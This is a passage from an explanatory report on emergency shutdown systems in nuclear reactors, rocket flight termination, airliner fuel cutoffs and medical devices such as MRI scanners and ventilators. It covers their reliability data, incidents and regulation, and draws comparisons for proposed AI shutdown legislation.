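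Operators check the channels' readings every 12 hours. Technicians test the channels' electronics every three months and each train and breaker every two months. They measure how long the rods take to fall at each refueling or every 18 months. Spare breakers let them open a trip breaker without shutting down the plant, so they test almost everything except the full drop of the rods while the reactor is running.

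Testing involves a compromise between missed stops and false ones. Until 1986, technicians put a channel under test into its tripped state, so a signal from one other channel would stop the reactor. Westinghouse then won approval to bypass the channel instead and to test it quarterly rather than monthly. Bypassing prevents some false trips but leaves three working channels during the test. Eide and colleagues found no significant harm from the change, because channels contribute little to the chance that a trip fails.

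### Heat after the trip

A trip ends the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments left in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is roughly 6% of full power just after the trip, about 1% after an hour or two, and 0.5% after a day. A large reactor produces more than 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so an hour after a trip its operators must still remove about 30 megawatts. If they can't, the cooling water boils away and the fuel melts. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

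A reactor in its safe state therefore has its rods inserted and its cooling running. Cutting all electricity to the site would drop the rods but also stop most of the pumps. Engineers treat cooling as a separate safety function and track its reliability separately. For example, Idaho National Laboratory studied the systems that remove this heat at 93 American reactors, using failure data from 1998 to 2022, and found no significant trend in their reliability.

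### Browns Ferry: the command arrived and the rods stuck

In General Electric's boiling-water reactors, the control rods enter from below, so water pressure has to push them up. During a trip, valves admit high-pressure water beneath a piston on each rod's drive, and other valves let the water above the piston escape into large pipes called the scram discharge volume. The command is fail-safe because electrically held air valves keep the system from acting, so a loss of power or air pressure triggers it.

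On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama manually tripped the reactor at about a third of full power, as part of a routine shutdown. The NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980) reports that 76 of the 185 control rods did not insert fully, all of them on the east side of the core. A second attempt left 59 rods partly out, and a third left 47. The fourth inserted all the rods, about 15 minutes after the first attempt.

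The electrical and air systems had worked. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, explains that the eastern discharge pipes were already almost full of water, which left too little room for the water above the pistons. One clue was that switches at the low end of the system registered the discharged water 19 seconds after the trip, instead of the usual 42 to 54. Lanik estimates that only about 40 of the roughly 300 gallons of space remained free.

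The designers had foreseen this danger and installed four float switches that should have tripped the reactor automatically before too much water collected. But the switches were in a separate tank on the west side, and the eastern pipes drained into it through about 150 feet of two-inch pipe that dropped less than two feet. The tank could empty faster than the pipe filled it, so the eastern pipes could fill up while the tank stayed nearly dry. All four switches could therefore have been working and still not detected the water, and a fifth in the same tank would not have helped. Investigators never established why the water had collected.

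Repeating the command immediately would not have worked either. After a trip, water leaking past the drives' seals fills the discharge pipes within about two minutes, so operators have to reset the trip and let the pipes drain before trying again. At Browns Ferry, they drained the pipes for 93 seconds before the second attempt and 53 seconds before the third, and each time the rods moved about as far as the freed space allowed.

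The NRC had sent out a bulletin about degraded discharge volumes on June 12, sixteen days before the event, according to the NRC's *Issue 41*. Afterwards it gave operators of running General Electric reactors three days to check for water and 20 days to carry out two real trips, one manual and one automatic, with more than half the rods withdrawn. The tests and inspections turned up hidden faults at other plants:

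- At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, wrong parts had disabled the backup trip valves on both reactors.
- At Hatch Unit 2, two of the four float switches had collapsed floats.
- At Millstone 1, a relay meant to stop anyone from resetting a trip before the rods were in had never been connected.

Such finds are a good argument for testing the whole chain, because a test confined to the signals would miss a full pipe.

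### Salem: the fail-safe device stuck

On February 22, 1983, during startup at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the logic sent a trip command, but neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, investigators concentrated on the reasons for the manual trip and missed the failure of both breakers. The plant restarted, and on February 25 both breakers failed again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983).

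The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the automatic trip's failure to excessive wear caused by improper maintenance of the undervoltage devices. These fail-safe devices stuck, but the manual trip succeeded because it also energized the shunt coils, which need electricity to work. The automatic signal did not energize the shunt coils at the time. Fail-safe design protects against the loss of a signal or power supply, but it does not prevent a worn mechanism from jamming.

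The failure of February 22 went unnoticed because the reactor had stopped. Someone has to check which device stopped a process, as well as whether it stopped. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* notes that plants had already reported cases in which one breaker of a pair failed to open. The other breaker's success in those cases was little reassurance, because two breakers of the same type, maintained by the same crew, tend to wear out together.

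The main technical fix was to make the automatic signal energize the shunt coil as well. Eide and colleagues say this change would have prevented the Salem failures. Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* reports that Salem's owner also proposed testing each undervoltage coil every 31 days. An NRC task force recommended an additional, different trip system for Westinghouse reactors. At an NRC meeting on the task force's report, the adviser W. Kerr asked how that fix suited a problem caused by poor maintenance and management.

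In data up to 1982, Westinghouse trip breakers failed to open about four times per thousand demands. For 1984 to 1995, the rate was 0.29 per thousand (Eide et al.), counting only failures of the undervoltage coil and the breaker's own mechanism. Because this figure excludes the shunt coil, the fourteenfold improvement must have come mostly from better maintenance. The shunt coil reduces the risk further because it is unlikely to jam for the same reason as the undervoltage coil.

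### The rule on failed trips

In 1984 the NRC adopted *§ 50.62 Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram*, a rule covering cases where a foreseeable disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, coincides with a failed trip. The concern dated from 1969, when an advisory committee suggested that shared faults might make trip systems less reliable than previously thought. Until then, engineers had estimated that the combination would occur less than once per million years of operation and had not designed plants to withstand it.

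Under the rule, every pressurized-water reactor must have separate equipment that starts the emergency feedwater and shuts off the turbine. This equipment must be of a different kind from the trip system at every stage from the sensors' output to the final devices it operates, though the two may share sensors. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, different way of cutting power to the rods, but Westinghouse reactors, the kind that failed at Salem, do not. General Electric reactors need another way of releasing the air that holds the rods' valves shut, and a system that injects boron, which absorbs neutrons as the rods do. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 50.62 Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram*.

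The rule matters for any shutdown requirement because it covers what the operator will do if the shutdown fails. None of the American AI bills covers this.

### How often a trip system would fail

After Salem, the NRC commissioned a series of studies, NUREG/CR-5500, to estimate the trip systems' probability of failure on demand (PFD) from operating records. For the Westinghouse study, engineers reviewed about 15,000 event reports from 1984 to 1995. In that time the reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips, and the trip system as a whole never failed. Including tests of the two trains, there were 5,107 demands and no failures. By the arithmetic used earlier for test runs, that supports a PFD below about 0.0006 with 95% confidence.

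Eide and colleagues thought the system was considerably more reliable than so few demands could show. They therefore built a fault tree, a model of which combinations of failed parts would disable the whole system, and used the parts' failure records to estimate how likely those combinations were. They estimated a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.000022, or one failure in about 45,000 demands, with a 90% range from 0.0000058 to 0.000057. Confirming that estimate from actual demands would take about 136,000 consecutive demands without a failure, or some 320 years at the rate of the study period.

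Three companion NRC studies cover the other American manufacturers: *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*. Where a manufacturer had several designs, the table shows the range.

| Manufacturer | Data period | Failures per million demands, automatic trip only | The same, if operators can also trip by hand | Share from common-cause failures |
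|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 1984–1995 | 20 to 22 | 4.5 to 5.5 | About 95% |
| General Electric | 1984–1995 | 5.8 | 2.6 | Nearly 100% |
| Combustion Engineering | 1984–1998 | 6.5 to 7.5 | 1.6 to 5.7 | 99% |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 1984–1998 | 0.78 to 1.6 | 0.0087 to 0.84 | Over 99% |

Common-cause failures account for nearly all the risk. In the Westinghouse study, the largest contributor is a pair of electronic cards, one in each train, that pass the trip signal to the breakers. A single card fails about 340 times in a million demands. If the cards failed independently, both would fail together about 0.12 times in a million. Eide and colleagues estimate that both fail 10 times in a million, nearly ninety times as often, because they assume that about 3% of card failures affect both cards.

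The 3% figure is weakly supported, because the main calculation includes no joint failure of these cards and the fraction comes largely from other parts of the system. One joint failure did occur in 1989, when maintenance work disabled both cards at a plant. Eide and colleagues left it out because the reactor was shut down and technicians found the fault before it restarted. Excluding it seems generous, since in 1991 another card damaged in maintenance went unnoticed until an unplanned trip revealed it. If the shared fraction were 12%, the figure that Norwegian researchers proposed for offshore shutdown valves, the system's total would rise from 22 failures per million demands to about 53, which would still be very good.

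Modeling errors can matter just as much. *Final Reports* (Newberry, 2001) includes outside reviewers' comments on drafts of the last two studies. The owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants pointed out that the draft gave one design four trip breakers when it has six. The scenario that made up 52% of the design's calculated failure probability would have ended in a successful shutdown. The analysts corrected the model. Individual Westinghouse plants' own estimates ranged from 1.2 to 180 failures per million demands. Eide and colleagues believe most of this spread came from differences in assumptions and generic data, and little from real differences between plants.

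The figures are best read as orders of magnitude, and the smallest are hardly reliable even at that precision. For one Babcock & Wilcox design with manual trips, the table implies one failure in 115 million demands. No operating record could confirm that rate, and it depends on the assumption that operators fail to press the button only one time in a hundred.

The evidence on how faults are discovered is firmer. In the Combustion Engineering study, real trips revealed only two component failures, and staff found nearly all the rest through tests or routine tours of the plant. Across all manufacturers, wear or parts drifting out of specification caused 80% of the common-cause events, most of which left the parts degraded but still working. Frequent testing works well against such faults because technicians can replace a worn part before both it and its duplicate fail. Testing would help less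 with a design error like the one at Browns Ferry, which was present from the start.

These studies are old. Eide (2016) says in *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability* that nobody had updated the Westinghouse study by then. He counted one failure of the trip-signal cards in about 6,500 tests from 1998 to 2015, which suggests that the cards had become slightly more reliable.

### Digital systems and shared software

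Voting among four channels does not help if they all run the same program and fail in the same way at the same time. In a 1993 policy, the NRC told companies proposing digital systems to assess whether a common failure could defeat them, and to analyze each such failure for every event in the plant's safety analysis. If a common failure could disable a safety function, the company had to provide a different way to perform that function.

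In August 2022, NRC staff proposed letting companies use risk estimates to show that a plant had enough layers of protection, even without a second automatic system of a different kind (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on May 25, 2023 (NRC, *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2022 Commission Papers*). A company can now either build a different kind of backup or use risk estimates to argue that it needs less.

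Some evidence supports the more relaxed approach. The Combustion Engineering study found that using digital rather than analog calculators to monitor the core did not change the trip system's estimated reliability. Eide found no common-cause failures from 1998 to 2015 among the digital channel processors that 12 Westinghouse plants had installed, although two events might have developed into common-cause failures. In one of them, technicians had calibrated equipment with the wrong instrument.

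That record covers only about 196 reactor-years of operation. A shared fault that appeared on average once every 65 reactor-years would have had a one-in-twenty chance of not appearing in that time. A risk estimate also requires a failure probability for the software, which is hard to establish and which the older policy did not depend on.

### Who can stop a reactor, and from where

In a nuclear plant, "remote shutdown" means shutting the reactor down from outside the main control room but still on the site. Criterion 19 of the NRC's General Design Criteria, the minimum requirements for plant design, requires equipment outside the control room that can promptly stop the reactor, keep it safe while it is still hot, and make it possible to cool it down later. This equipment is usually a remote shutdown panel, which operators would use if, for example, smoke drove them out of the control room.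 The panel needs gauges as well as switches because operators have to manage the cooling for hours.

The remote shutdown panel is for cases where operators lose the use of the control room. It doesn't help if the operators can't or won't stop the reactor. The NRC has no switch of its own for that case and relies on legal orders. An off-site switch could stop the reactor, but people at the plant would still have to manage the decay heat, and the switch would give attackers a new way in.

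On March 24, 1987, the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) heard that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant had been sleeping on duty. On one occasion, a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had dozed off at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. On March 31, the NRC ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to the agency's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already down for refueling.

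The process took about eight and a half days from the first report to the deadline. That is much slower than a trip, which takes seconds, but the automatic system remained available throughout for sudden emergencies. The order addressed a slower danger, that the people in charge could no longer be trusted.

The NRC issued the order although no accident had happened. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) attributes the order to the loss of "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. This is a much lower threshold than the AI Kill Switch Act's, which requires an incident. The NRC can use the lower threshold because a reactor needs a license to run, so its operator has to keep satisfying the regulator. The AI bill would create no such license.

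Philadelphia Electric's own staff carried out the order. A regulator that works this way relies on the company to obey. The company probably will if it has a fixed site and a license to lose, and if grid operators would notice its hundreds of megawatts of output disappearing.

The order's strictest terms covered restarting, which required the company to submit a detailed plan and wait for the NRC to approve it. In April 1989, two years after the shutdown, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). The plant still had to work through a checklist of technical items before returning to full power.

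## Flight termination systems and fuel cutoff in aviation

A flight termination system is equipment on a rocket that lets a safety officer destroy it by radio if it veers toward a populated area. On American rocket ranges, that officer does not work for the company launching the rocket. US rules require the system wherever a failed launch could do serious harm to people on the ground, and test ranges also require it on some uncrewed aircraft. This makes it the clearest case of a mandatory remote stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, can order a reactor to shut down but cannot shut one down remotely itself. Airliners have no remote shutdown either, so only the pilots can cut off fuel to the engines.

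### Who holds the switch

The main technical standard is the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319. The military test ranges developed it with NASA, the Department of Energy and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches. Sweden's Esrange launch site follows it with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

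Under RCC 319, the range's safety staff control the termination system from the time the vehicle is assembled on the range, and they operate the consoles during the countdown. The organization launching the rocket may not activate the system without their approval. The safety staff also review the design, monitor the tests and must approve any later modification. A range can waive its control of the system.

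This separation is useful because a launch company has a reason to wait. A rocket and its payload can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they might return to course within a few seconds. The safety officer has much less to lose by acting early.

### From the console to the charges

The officer sends an arm command and then a terminate command. The receivers on the rocket ignore the terminate command unless they have already accepted the arm command. In one common design, each command is a combination of radio tones. Tones A and C together arm the system, and tones A and B then end the flight.

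The final element depends on the vehicle. On a solid-fuel rocket, explosive charges break open the motor casing, which releases the pressure and ends the thrust. On a liquid-fuel rocket, the charges usually rupture the tanks and disperse the propellant, and the officer must be able to shut down the engines first. An uncrewed aircraft may instead move its control surfaces so that it can no longer glide. Because termination must be irrevocable, the last step of the shutdown chain, preventing a restart, requires no further action.

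Designers must assume that the rocket is already failing when the command arrives. The system therefore has its own power supply and must keep working while the vehicle tumbles or breaks apart. Except in a few components, such as antennas, no single fault may disable the system, so designers install two of nearly everything and mount the two copies well apart, for example on opposite sides of the rocket. The radio signal must be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than the receivers need across 95% of the directions around the vehicle.

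Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action. Tracking delays and the officer's reaction time add to that, and a rocket keeps moving toward people throughout. A slower system can therefore force a range to restrict the flight path.

### When the link is lost

A rocket that loses its radio link could keep flying with nobody able to stop it. Designers can prevent this by adding a dead-man's switch, which RCC 319 calls a fail-safe. If a receiver misses the ground station's signal for longer than a set time, it arms and fires the termination system. The permitted gap depends on the vehicle's performance, and the timer resets if the signal returns. A similar circuit responds to falling battery voltage. It has to act while there is still enough power to fire the charges, so the delay in newer receivers is only 10 to 20 milliseconds.

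A false alarm would destroy a healthy rocket. Designers can reduce this risk by connecting the two receivers so that each sends the other an inhibit signal while it detects no problem. Neither then fires because of a lost link or low voltage unless the other has also detected a problem. A receiver that has failed completely sends no inhibit signal, so it cannot block the other. The officer's command needs only one working receiver, and the fail-safe cannot block it. The design therefore keeps both false stops and missed stops low.

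A fail-safe also reduces how much the designers have to prove. RCC 319 allows looser requirements for a part whose failure would end the flight, such as a battery or a valve that closes when it loses power. In return, the launching organization must accept the risk of losing its rocket to a false alarm.

The termination requirements for remotely piloted aircraft on test ranges depend on whether the aircraft has an autopilot. An aircraft without one must be unable to glide once it loses its control link, so that it comes down inside the cleared area. An aircraft with an autopilot could keep flying without a control link, so it needs a separate termination link that its ordinary controls cannot override. These rules apply only where a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a termination system, so they do not cover the average drone.

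### Autonomous termination

In the autonomous version, a computer on the rocket compares its position and speed with limits that engineers loaded before launch. The computer fires the charges if the rocket crosses a limit, behaves erratically or starts to break up. It needs no radio command, so a lost link or a slow officer can't delay it. People still decide when the charges should fire, but they do so in advance by choosing the limits.

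RCC 319 requires at least two independent sources of tracking data, such as satellite navigation and inertial sensors, with no gap longer than three seconds. It also has demanding rules for software:

- Independent reviewers must verify the program before production of the system begins, and again after any change.
- The program may contain no undocumented features or back doors.
- Designers must consider faults as small as a single flipped bit in memory.
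- The range must be able to check remotely that the computer holds the right software and limits.

Even then, an autonomous system may replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

### Where the 0.999 comes from

The FAA's launch rules, Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, tie the required reliability to the harm that a failure could do. If a given failure would kill or seriously injure more than 0.01 people outside controlled areas on average, the launch needs a flight safety system with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. An FAA notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains that this system includes tracking equipment as well as the termination system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a "reduced reliability" system is enough. It falls under a more general rule, *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*,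 which requires that no credible fault increase the risk to the public.

Testing alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successes to support a figure of 0.999, and nobody is going to blow up 3,000 rockets. Redundancy makes the problem much smaller. If either of two identical sets of equipment can end the flight, and each fails with probability p, then with β again as the shared fraction of failures, the system fails with a probability of about

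p² + βp

Setting this to 0.001 gives the highest failure probability each set may have. The table shows that probability and the number of failure-free tests needed to demonstrate it with 95% confidence.

| Failures that disable both sets (β) | Highest allowed failure probability for one set | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | About 95 |
| 5% | 1.5% | About 195 |
| 12% | 0.8% | About 380 |

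Technicians can run these tests on individual components instead of a complete set or a whole rocket. They can test a receiver repeatedly on a bench and fire sample detonators from each production batch. If every component passes 195 tests, the result is as good as the whole set passing 195, provided that the components fail independently and assembly creates no new faults.

Bench tests are only useful if they are at least as harsh as the flight. Under RCC 319, a typical electronic component goes through ten burn-in cycles and then eight cycles of heat and cold before a launch range accepts it. The units used to qualify the design go through 24 cycles, with hotter and colder extremes. Until a type of rocket has flown three times, engineers must add 4 decibels to the predicted vibration, which multiplies its power by about two and a half. If the manufacturer moves production or stops it for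 more than three years, the component must qualify again. Before launch, technicians test the assembled system from end to end.

A reliability analysis then combines the evidence. An earlier version of the FAA's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required a statistically valid model that used the actual or predicted reliability of every component and accounted for storage, transport and maintenance. RCC 319 also calls for a reliability analysis. Unless a range decides otherwise, however, a system is deemed to meet the 0.999 requirement once it complies with the standard's design rules, component tests and preflight checks.

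So the 0.999 is a prediction about a design, and nobody has measured it directly. Prediction is probably the only practical way to support such a number, but component tests do not reveal β, and the table shows how much the prediction depends on it. The tests also don't show whether the charges will stop the rocket once they fire.

### Starship, April 2023

That last weakness became apparent on April 20, 2023, when SpaceX launched the first complete Starship rocket from Texas. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost altitude and began to tumble. According to SpaceX, the autonomous system then issued a destruct command and all the detonators fired as expected, but the rocket did not break up immediately. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds. Starship broke up over the Gulf of Mexico about four minutes after ignition, and nobody was hurt.

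Forty seconds is 160 times the 250-millisecond delay that most ranges accept. The system may well have met that limit, because the limit covers only the time until the termination action, and the detonators fired on time. Every component apparently worked, but the charges did not rupture the tanks enough to destroy such a large vehicle quickly. A reliability calculation that counted a fired detonator as a success would have missed the problem. Any shutdown requirement is safer if it defines success as the end of the dangerous process and sets the time limit for reaching that point.

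The FAA grounded Starship and oversaw SpaceX's investigation, which the agency closed on September 8, 2023 with a list of 63 corrective actions. These included tighter control over design changes and further analysis and testing of safety-critical systems, among them the autonomous flight safety system. SpaceX had to complete the actions that affected public safety and obtain a modified license before it could launch again. It reported that it had strengthened and requalified the termination system.

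Starship next flew on November 18, seven months after the first attempt. The flight termination system destroyed the upper stage late in its engine burn, and SpaceX reported no comparable delay. One success is little evidence of reliability, but the flight tested what bench tests could not.

### Why airliners have no such switch

Each engine on an airliner has its own fuel cutoff in the cockpit. On a Boeing 787, it is a switch with two positions, RUN and CUTOFF, and a locking feature to prevent accidental movement. Pilots use these switches to shut down the engines after a flight, or to stop one that is on fire. A twin-engine airliner can keep flying on one engine, so stopping one is usually safe. If both stop, the plane can only glide, and near the ground the pilots have almost no time to find somewhere to land.

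Whether stopping is safe can change within seconds. Before each takeoff, the crew calculates a decision speed. Below it, they can still stop on the runway, but above it they should normally take off even if an engine fails. An official on the ground with a remote cutoff would have to know whether the aircraft had passed that speed, and might see the data a few seconds late.

The presence of people on board is only part of the reason. RCC 319 also applies to the powered part of a crewed rocket, and the range can delay destroying it after engine shutdown so the crew can escape. Airline passengers have no escape system, and airliners often fly over cities rather than a cleared stretch of ocean.

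The authorities can still stop air traffic by giving orders. On September 11, 2001, the FAA ordered every aircraft over the United States to land, and about 4,500 did so without incident, according to the 9/11 Commission. The order depended on pilots who had the controls and could choose where and how to land, so it could not have worked on the hijacked aircraft.

### Air India 171

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad for London. The latest official report is still the *Preliminary Report* (2025) by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. According to the report, both engines' fuel switches moved from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, about three seconds after the aircraft left the ground, and the engines began to slow down. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he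 did not.

The first switch returned to RUN about ten seconds after the cutoff, and the second about four seconds later. The engines began to relight, but the aircraft was too low for them to recover in time. It hit the buildings of a medical college, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

The bureau has not said who or what moved the switches. It noted in its report that in 2018 the FAA had warned that the locking feature was disengaged on similar switches in some Boeing 737s. The FAA did not consider this an unsafe condition, and Air India had not done the suggested inspections because they were not mandatory. In July 2026, the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism and were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026).

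On the first anniversary of the crash, the bureau stressed that the preliminary report was never meant to assign blame (Deccan Chronicle, *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe*, 2026). On November 18, the government asked the Supreme Court for another two to three weeks to finish the final report (Mehta, *Air India AI 171 Crash*).

Whatever caused the recorded sequence, having a separate switch for each engine gave no protection once both had moved, and reversing the command did not immediately reverse its effect. Adding a remote cutoff to equipment like this creates another way for the same sequence to begin.

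### Proposals for remote takeover

A remote takeover would avoid some of these problems, because the aircraft would keep flying under someone else's control. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush suggested developing technology to let air traffic controllers land a distressed airliner by remote control. In 2006 Boeing received a patent for an autopilot that people on the ground could activate and nobody on board could switch off.

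The idea returned in 2015, after a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The head of Germany's air traffic control organization called for a way to take over an aircraft from the ground. European regulators instead focused on keeping two people in the cockpit and on better medical and psychological checks. No major aviation regulator has since required remote takeover on airliners.

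The case for a remote takeover system is strongest when the pilot is the danger, as in these attacks. But such events are very rare, and the system would have to be on every flight, where a software fault or a forged command could take control away from a competent crew. It would also need a much better link than a rocket does, because one short message is enough to destroy a rocket, while someone landing an airliner from the ground may need a reliable connection for an hour or more.

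Some small aircraft now have a more modest system, Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020. If the pilot becomes incapacitated, a passenger can press a button, and the equipment on board chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the engine. It needs no controller on the ground, and a pilot who recovers can switch it off.

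## Emergency stops and remote access in medical devices

Some medical devices, such as the radiotherapy machines that treat tumors with X-rays, are safest when off, while others, such as ventilators, can kill a patient by stopping. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both kinds, and no American rule appears to require a remote off-switch on either. Hospital staff stop a dangerous machine with a nearby button, and manufacturers recall dangerous device models.

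The safe state differs from one device to the next:

| Device | Does cutting the power remove the danger? | What designers provide |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy machine | Yes, the beam ends at once | Emergency-off switches and door interlocks |
| MRI scanner | No, the magnet stays on | A button that removes the magnetic field |
| Infusion pump | It depends on the drug | An automatic stop with an alarm |
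| Ventilator | No, the patient may stop breathing | Alarms and a backup battery |
| Pacemaker | No, the patient's heart may stop | A simpler backup mode |

### Radiotherapy machines

Most radiotherapy machines are linear accelerators, which make X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target, so cutting the power stops the radiation. Staff normally end a treatment from a console outside the room. If the normal controls fail, an emergency-off switch stops the X-rays and the machine's movements, and can also cut the electricity in a fire, according to AuntMinnie's *Relaxing rigid timing of linac safety tests may offer benefits*. Illinois rules published by Justia also require each door of the treatment room to have an interlock, which stops the beam when someone opens the door.

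States differ on how often clinics must test emergency-off switches. Oregon's *OAR 333-123-0040* requires clinics to check, at least weekly, the door interlocks, the switches that start and end the beam, and at least one emergency power cutoff. Brezovich and Popple (2014), in *Patient safety considerations concerning the scheduling of emergency‐off system tests*, report that other states allow one, three or six months between tests, and that some set no interval. By the formula used earlier for valves, the average chance of a hidden fault is proportional to the interval, so a switch tested every six months is about 26 times as likely to fail when needed as one tested weekly.

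Brezovich, a physicist in Alabama, supports the tests but wants the state to give clinics more leeway on when to run them. Alternating gaps of four and ten days, instead of testing every seventh day, would raise the average chance of a hidden fault by only about 18%.

These are only ratios, because there is little published data on how often the switches break. The NRC estimated the probability of failure for trip systems across many reactors, but nobody seems to have done the same for these switches across many hospitals.

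### The quench button on an MRI scanner

An MRI scanner makes images with a very strong magnet, usually a superconducting coil. The coil carries current without resistance as long as liquid helium keeps it cold. Once the current is flowing, it needs no outside power, so the magnetic field stays on overnight and during power cuts and can pull a steel gas cylinder into the scanner at any time.

Staff can remove an MRI scanner's magnetic field in an emergency by pressing a button that starts a quench. Heaters warm part of the superconducting coil until its electrical resistance returns. The resistance turns the current's energy into heat, which boils off the liquid helium through a vent. The scanner cannot work again until engineers have refilled the helium and recharged the magnet. On GE Healthcare scanners, a component called the magnet rundown unit starts the quench, according to AuntMinnie.

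This stop is not fail-safe, because the unit has to send power to the heaters. If someone disconnects the unit, the magnet stays on and the scanner can keep making images, so the fault may stay hidden until an emergency.

This apparently happened at a Tata Memorial Hospital cancer center near Mumbai. On November 8, 2014, an orderly carried an oxygen cylinder into the scanner room, and the magnet trapped the orderly and a technician against the machine for almost four hours, AuntMinnie reports. The magnetic field would already have been on, although Firstpost's *Freak accident* attributes the accident to the metal activating it.

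Hospital officials said it should have taken 30 seconds to free the two men, according to Indian press reports quoted by the blog practiCal fMRI (2014). The hospital's own engineers arrived within minutes but could not switch off the magnet, and neither could a GE engineer who came an hour later. About two and a half hours after the accident, three more GE engineers arrived, replaced an electronic circuit and removed the field. GE had serviced the scanner six months earlier. The orderly broke a bone, and the technician suffered internal injuries and paralysis below the waist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Indian technician awarded compensation after accident*.

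Accounts differ on who had disabled the switch. The trade magazine 24x7 (2015) attributes the accident to service personnel who incorrectly disconnected the rundown unit. GE denied any manufacturing defect. It said that either service personnel or users had modified some scanners in India, according to the American Hospital Association (2015). The plaintiffs alleged that GE itself had disabled the switch. GE compensated the technician more than two years after the accident.

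The motive may have been money. The blog practiCal fMRI reports rumors that some sites bypass the quench circuit to avoid paying to recharge the magnet after an accidental press. If so, people removed the protection because false alarms were expensive, as sometimes happens in process plants.

On February 18, 2015, the FDA published a recall in its most serious class. It covered 12,968 scanners, 5,708 of them in the United States, and included every superconducting model GE had made since 1985. The scanners stayed in their hospitals, and GE asked customers to run a four-step test to confirm that the rundown unit was connected. This suggests that GE could not tell from its own records which scanners had a working stop.

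Siemens, another manufacturer, checks the connection continuously, according to a Siemens service engineer whom the blog's author consulted. A current too weak to start a quench always flows through the heaters. If a connector corrodes or comes loose, the measured resistance changes and an alarm sounds, as had recently happened at the author's site. The system tests the backup battery at 2 a.m. each day, and the scanner will not run if the battery fails. Once a year, an engineer connects a device that simulates the magnet, then presses the real buttons. The scanner sends the test records to Siemens, which dispatches an engineer if about a year passes without a test.

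This is a good way to test a stop that is too expensive to use, and the battery rule is especially sensible because it keeps the scanner from running without that part of its protection. But the engineer was describing the company's own product, and a test with a simulated magnet cannot show that the real coil would quench.

*Projectile Cylinder Accidents Resulting from the Presence of Ferromagnetic Nitrous Oxide* (Chaljub et al., 2001) describes an earlier failure than the one in Mumbai. A cylinder lodged against a patient's jaw inside a scanner, and when a technologist tried to quench the magnet, the apparatus failed. Three staff members had to pull the patient, who had facial fractures, out through the other end. These cases show that quench systems can fail in a real emergency, but not how often, because there seems to be no published count of the times they worked.

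### Devices that have to keep running

IEC 60601, the main family of international standards for electrical medical equipment, classes a function as "essential performance" if losing it, or letting it fall outside limits set by the manufacturer, would create an unacceptable risk. The equipment must maintain that performance in normal use and after any single fault. A ventilator therefore cannot respond to a fault by shutting down, as a machine tool usually can, because the shutdown could kill the patient.

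For an intensive-care ventilator, essential performance means delivering breaths within the limits staff have set, or raising an alarm. The alarm is an acceptable substitute because a nurse can squeeze air into the patient's lungs by hand while a colleague fetches another machine, but it does not help the patient if nobody is close enough to hear it.

Infusion pumps, which feed drugs or fluids into a vein, can endanger a patient by running or by stopping. If a pump detects air in the tube, it stops and sounds an alarm, because a large bubble in the bloodstream can kill. But if the drug is keeping up the patient's blood pressure, the interruption can also kill within minutes, so staff have to restore the flow quickly. A remote official who wanted to stop a faulty model of pump would need to know what each pump was delivering.

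Implanted devices come under a different series of standards, ISO 14708, but the same reasoning applies. An alarm is little use to someone whose pacemaker stops while they are walking down the street, so the pacemaker falls back on a simpler program instead of stopping. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers switch to "Safety Mode" after three resets within 48 hours, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*.

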